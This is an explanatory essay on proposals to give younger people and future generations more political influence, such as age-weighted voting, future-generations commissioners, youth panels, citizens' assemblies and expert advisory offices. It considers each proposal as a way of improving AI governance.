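William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests giving younger people's votes more weight, roughly in proportion to their remaining life expectancy. Under his scheme in *Age-Weighted Voting* (2019), a vote counts six times at ages 18 to 27, five times at 28 to 37, and so on down to once from age 68. This would lower the median voter's age in the United States from about 55 to 40. MacAskill thinks politics with a longer time horizon would handle risks from advanced AI better, but he says age-weighted voting needs much more investigation before he would endorse it.

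He argues that the system treats people equally over a whole life, since everyone has the heavier votes while young. It would also be kinder to people who die early. Someone who votes from 18 until her death at 48 currently gets half as many years of voting as someone who dies at 78. With MacAskill's weights she would get 71 percent as much voting power:

(6 + 5 + 4) / (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 15/21 ≈ 0.71

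This equality doesn't hold for people who are already old when the system starts. A 70-year-old would have had an ordinary vote all her life, and teenagers would then get six times her influence. MacAskill suggests delaying the change by twenty years so that today's older voters have little to lose, but that could be too late to help with AI governance.

MacAskill also relies on the median voter theorem. If voters' preferences fall along a single line and each voter prefers options closer to her own position, the median voter's choice beats every alternative in a majority vote. The system would therefore move the decisive vote from people in their fifties to people around 40, not to teenagers. In Pew's February 2026 survey, those two age groups were about equally likely to expect AI to harm society, so a median voter of 40 would hardly differ from one of 55 in that expectation.

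John finds no stable relationship between age and support for long-term policy. He cites Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who asked 1,213 Americans about a Social Security reform with costs now and benefits later. Age had no discernible effect on their answers. People mainly doubted that the policy would work or that later politicians would keep the promise. In the Swiss referendums described earlier, a 20-year-old was about 10 percent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. John thinks many of the other age differences reflect present needs, such as unemployment benefits. He may be too quick to dismiss the referendums on building projects, where support did fall with age, but the effect is not large enough to justify a change this drastic.

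One of MacAskill's readers objected that politicians would exploit the system by promising things like student debt relief, which would help young voters without helping anyone in 2060.

Other philosophers defend weighted votes without claiming that they produce better decisions. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, starts from the principle that people's say in a decision should be proportional to how much it affects them. Angell argues that the number of years a person will live with an election's results is a good rough measure of how much it affects them, because elections affect nearly everything in a country and many laws are hard to reverse.

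Poama and Volacu (2023) argue in *Too old to vote?* that most elections affect citizens' interests equally on average, which would justify equal votes. Angell's measure works well for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because young people would lose far more years, but it works badly for a decision about AI in hospitals next year. Elections combine both kinds of decision. Gosseries (2022) examines two arguments for weighting votes by age in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?* and finds neither conclusive.

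Moyn has suggested a harsher version in which people lose a tenth of their vote every two years after 65. If each cut were a tenth of the original vote, they would have no vote left at 85. The US Constitution bars the federal government and the states from denying or limiting the vote of anyone 18 or older because of age, so either scheme would need an amendment, which would be much less popular than an age limit for politicians.

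### Bodies that speak for the future

A government can also appoint someone of any age to defend future generations. This works only if officials take the role seriously, and a little evidence suggests that people do. John describes research in Japan in which parents voted for their children, and a sizable minority chose a different party from their own.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Welsh public bodies have a legal duty to consider the long term, and the commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations. The bodies must respond to the recommendations but can refuse to follow them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though cost was also a reason. The commissioner can put pressure on councils and hospitals over the AI they use, but the UK Parliament controls most of the law that applies to AI developers.

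Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament who study long-term trends and technology. In 2021 they held a hearing at which GPT-3, an early language model, answered questions as if it were an expert witness. The committee mostly writes reports and rarely handles bills, so its work on AI affects policy only if other committees or ministers take it up.

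Israel gave its Commission for Future Generations more power. From 2001, its head could demand information from ministries and delay legislation by asking for time to assess a bill before parliament voted. Parliament appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the commission in 2010, before AI became a major political issue. John writes that governments usually abolish such bodies for having too much formal power. This is a problem for anyone who wants such a commission to restrain AI companies, because one that could block a dangerous system would also make powerful enemies.

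The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. In it, governments promised to manage the risks of new technologies, but the declaration isn't binding and sets no rules for AI. The Global Digital Compact, adopted the same day, led more directly to action on AI. Under it, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments on AI governance in 2025.

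The European Commission has had a member responsible for intergenerational fairness since December 2024, when Glenn Micallef took office at 35. In 2025 the Commission asked 150 randomly selected citizens to help it prepare a strategy on the subject. The EU's AI Act was already law by then, and other commissioners are responsible for enforcing it.

### Youth panels and citizens' assemblies

Youth advisory panels are the easiest of these changes to make. Encode and other youth groups lobbied congressional leaders and White House officials, who could add young people to AI advisory boards within months. Ireland held a one-day National Youth Assembly on AI in October 2022, where young people drew up recommendations for the government. Panels like this let young people advise the government but not vote on its decisions. Officials also usually choose the members, who may be unusually interested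 in politics or technology.

A citizens' assembly avoids that problem by choosing members at random, then giving them time to question experts and discuss what they hear. Ireland's 2016 assembly had 100 members, and its recommendations led to the 2018 referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. An assembly can therefore influence national law within two years if politicians are willing to act on what it recommends.

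Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI between February and April 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, so the panel met too late to change the law's requirements, though it could still influence how governments apply them.

John proposes an assembly of randomly chosen voters under 40, with a reward for foresight. Thirty years later, a new assembly would judge their advice and set their pension bonuses. Another assembly would later judge that one in the same way, which should encourage each to look further ahead. John wants young members because they are likely to live long enough to collect the bonuses, so the scheme doesn't assume that young people care more about the future.

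The reward would probably be a weak incentive to reduce AI risk. A member who expected a catastrophe within ten years would already want to prevent it to save her own life, and a bonus in 2057 would add little. The scheme is better suited to slow harms, such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, but it would work only if the judges could tell that something had gone wrong.

### Expert staff

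People who think age matters little would rather improve the advice officials get. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Max Moran wants to revive, produced about 750 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress stopped funding it but never repealed the law that created it, so a single spending bill could bring it back. Hiring people who understand advanced AI would take longer, because companies pay them far more than Congress does.

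Jacobs and Matthews' result gives some support to this approach. If people reject long-term policies mainly because they doubt the policies will work, trustworthy advice could help more than a change of generation. But they studied ordinary citizens, and members of Congress also have donors and party leaders to think about. Better advice would do little to change the vote of a senator who already believes AI is dangerous but sides with the industry anyway. It also wouldn't address younger people's objection that they hold too few seats.

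### Discrimination, experience and disagreement among the young

Age limits treat a person's age as evidence of how well they can do the job. Current Affairs' *Old People Aren’t The Problem* calls this morally wrong and objects that Moyn's preferred limit of 65 or 70 would bar Sanders even if Vermont's voters still wanted him. Moyn told the magazine that he accepted this consequence because he saw no alternative. The article argues that voters already have one, since they can elect a younger challenger.

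Moyn denies that age limits are ageist. The Constitution already sets minimum ages for Congress, and everyone who lives long enough passes through the same ages. But someone who is too young only has to wait, whereas a limit of 75 would permanently exclude an 80-year-old, though she would have had fifty years in which to run for the House. A medical or cognitive test would be a fairer way to address illness than an age limit, and Change Research found broad support for requiring one, but there is no test for neglect of the future.

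Age limits would also remove people who know how to pass laws. In *How to Put an End to Problem of American Gerontocracy*, a book excerpt published by Literary Hub, Moyn suggests that older people could contribute in other ways. He quotes Cicero, who compared the old to a ship's pilot, who is useful even though others climb the masts. The comparison partly works against Moyn, since the pilot steers the ship. Still, retired senators could advise their successors, and some newcomers have long experience in state politics. Without such help, new members might depend more on lobbyists to explain AI, because House staff change jobs often.

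Young people also disagree with one another. Current Affairs points out that followers of far-right influencers such as Nick Fuentes tend to be young, so extra votes for the young wouldn't reliably produce more humane or far-sighted policies. This is no objection to giving the young a larger say on grounds of fairness. MacAskill compares empowering them to giving women the vote, which women deserved whether or not they agreed with one another.

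Younger decision-makers might not be more careful with AI, because Americans' views on AI regulation differ much more by party than by age. A young legislator from a party that opposes AI rules would probably vote against them.
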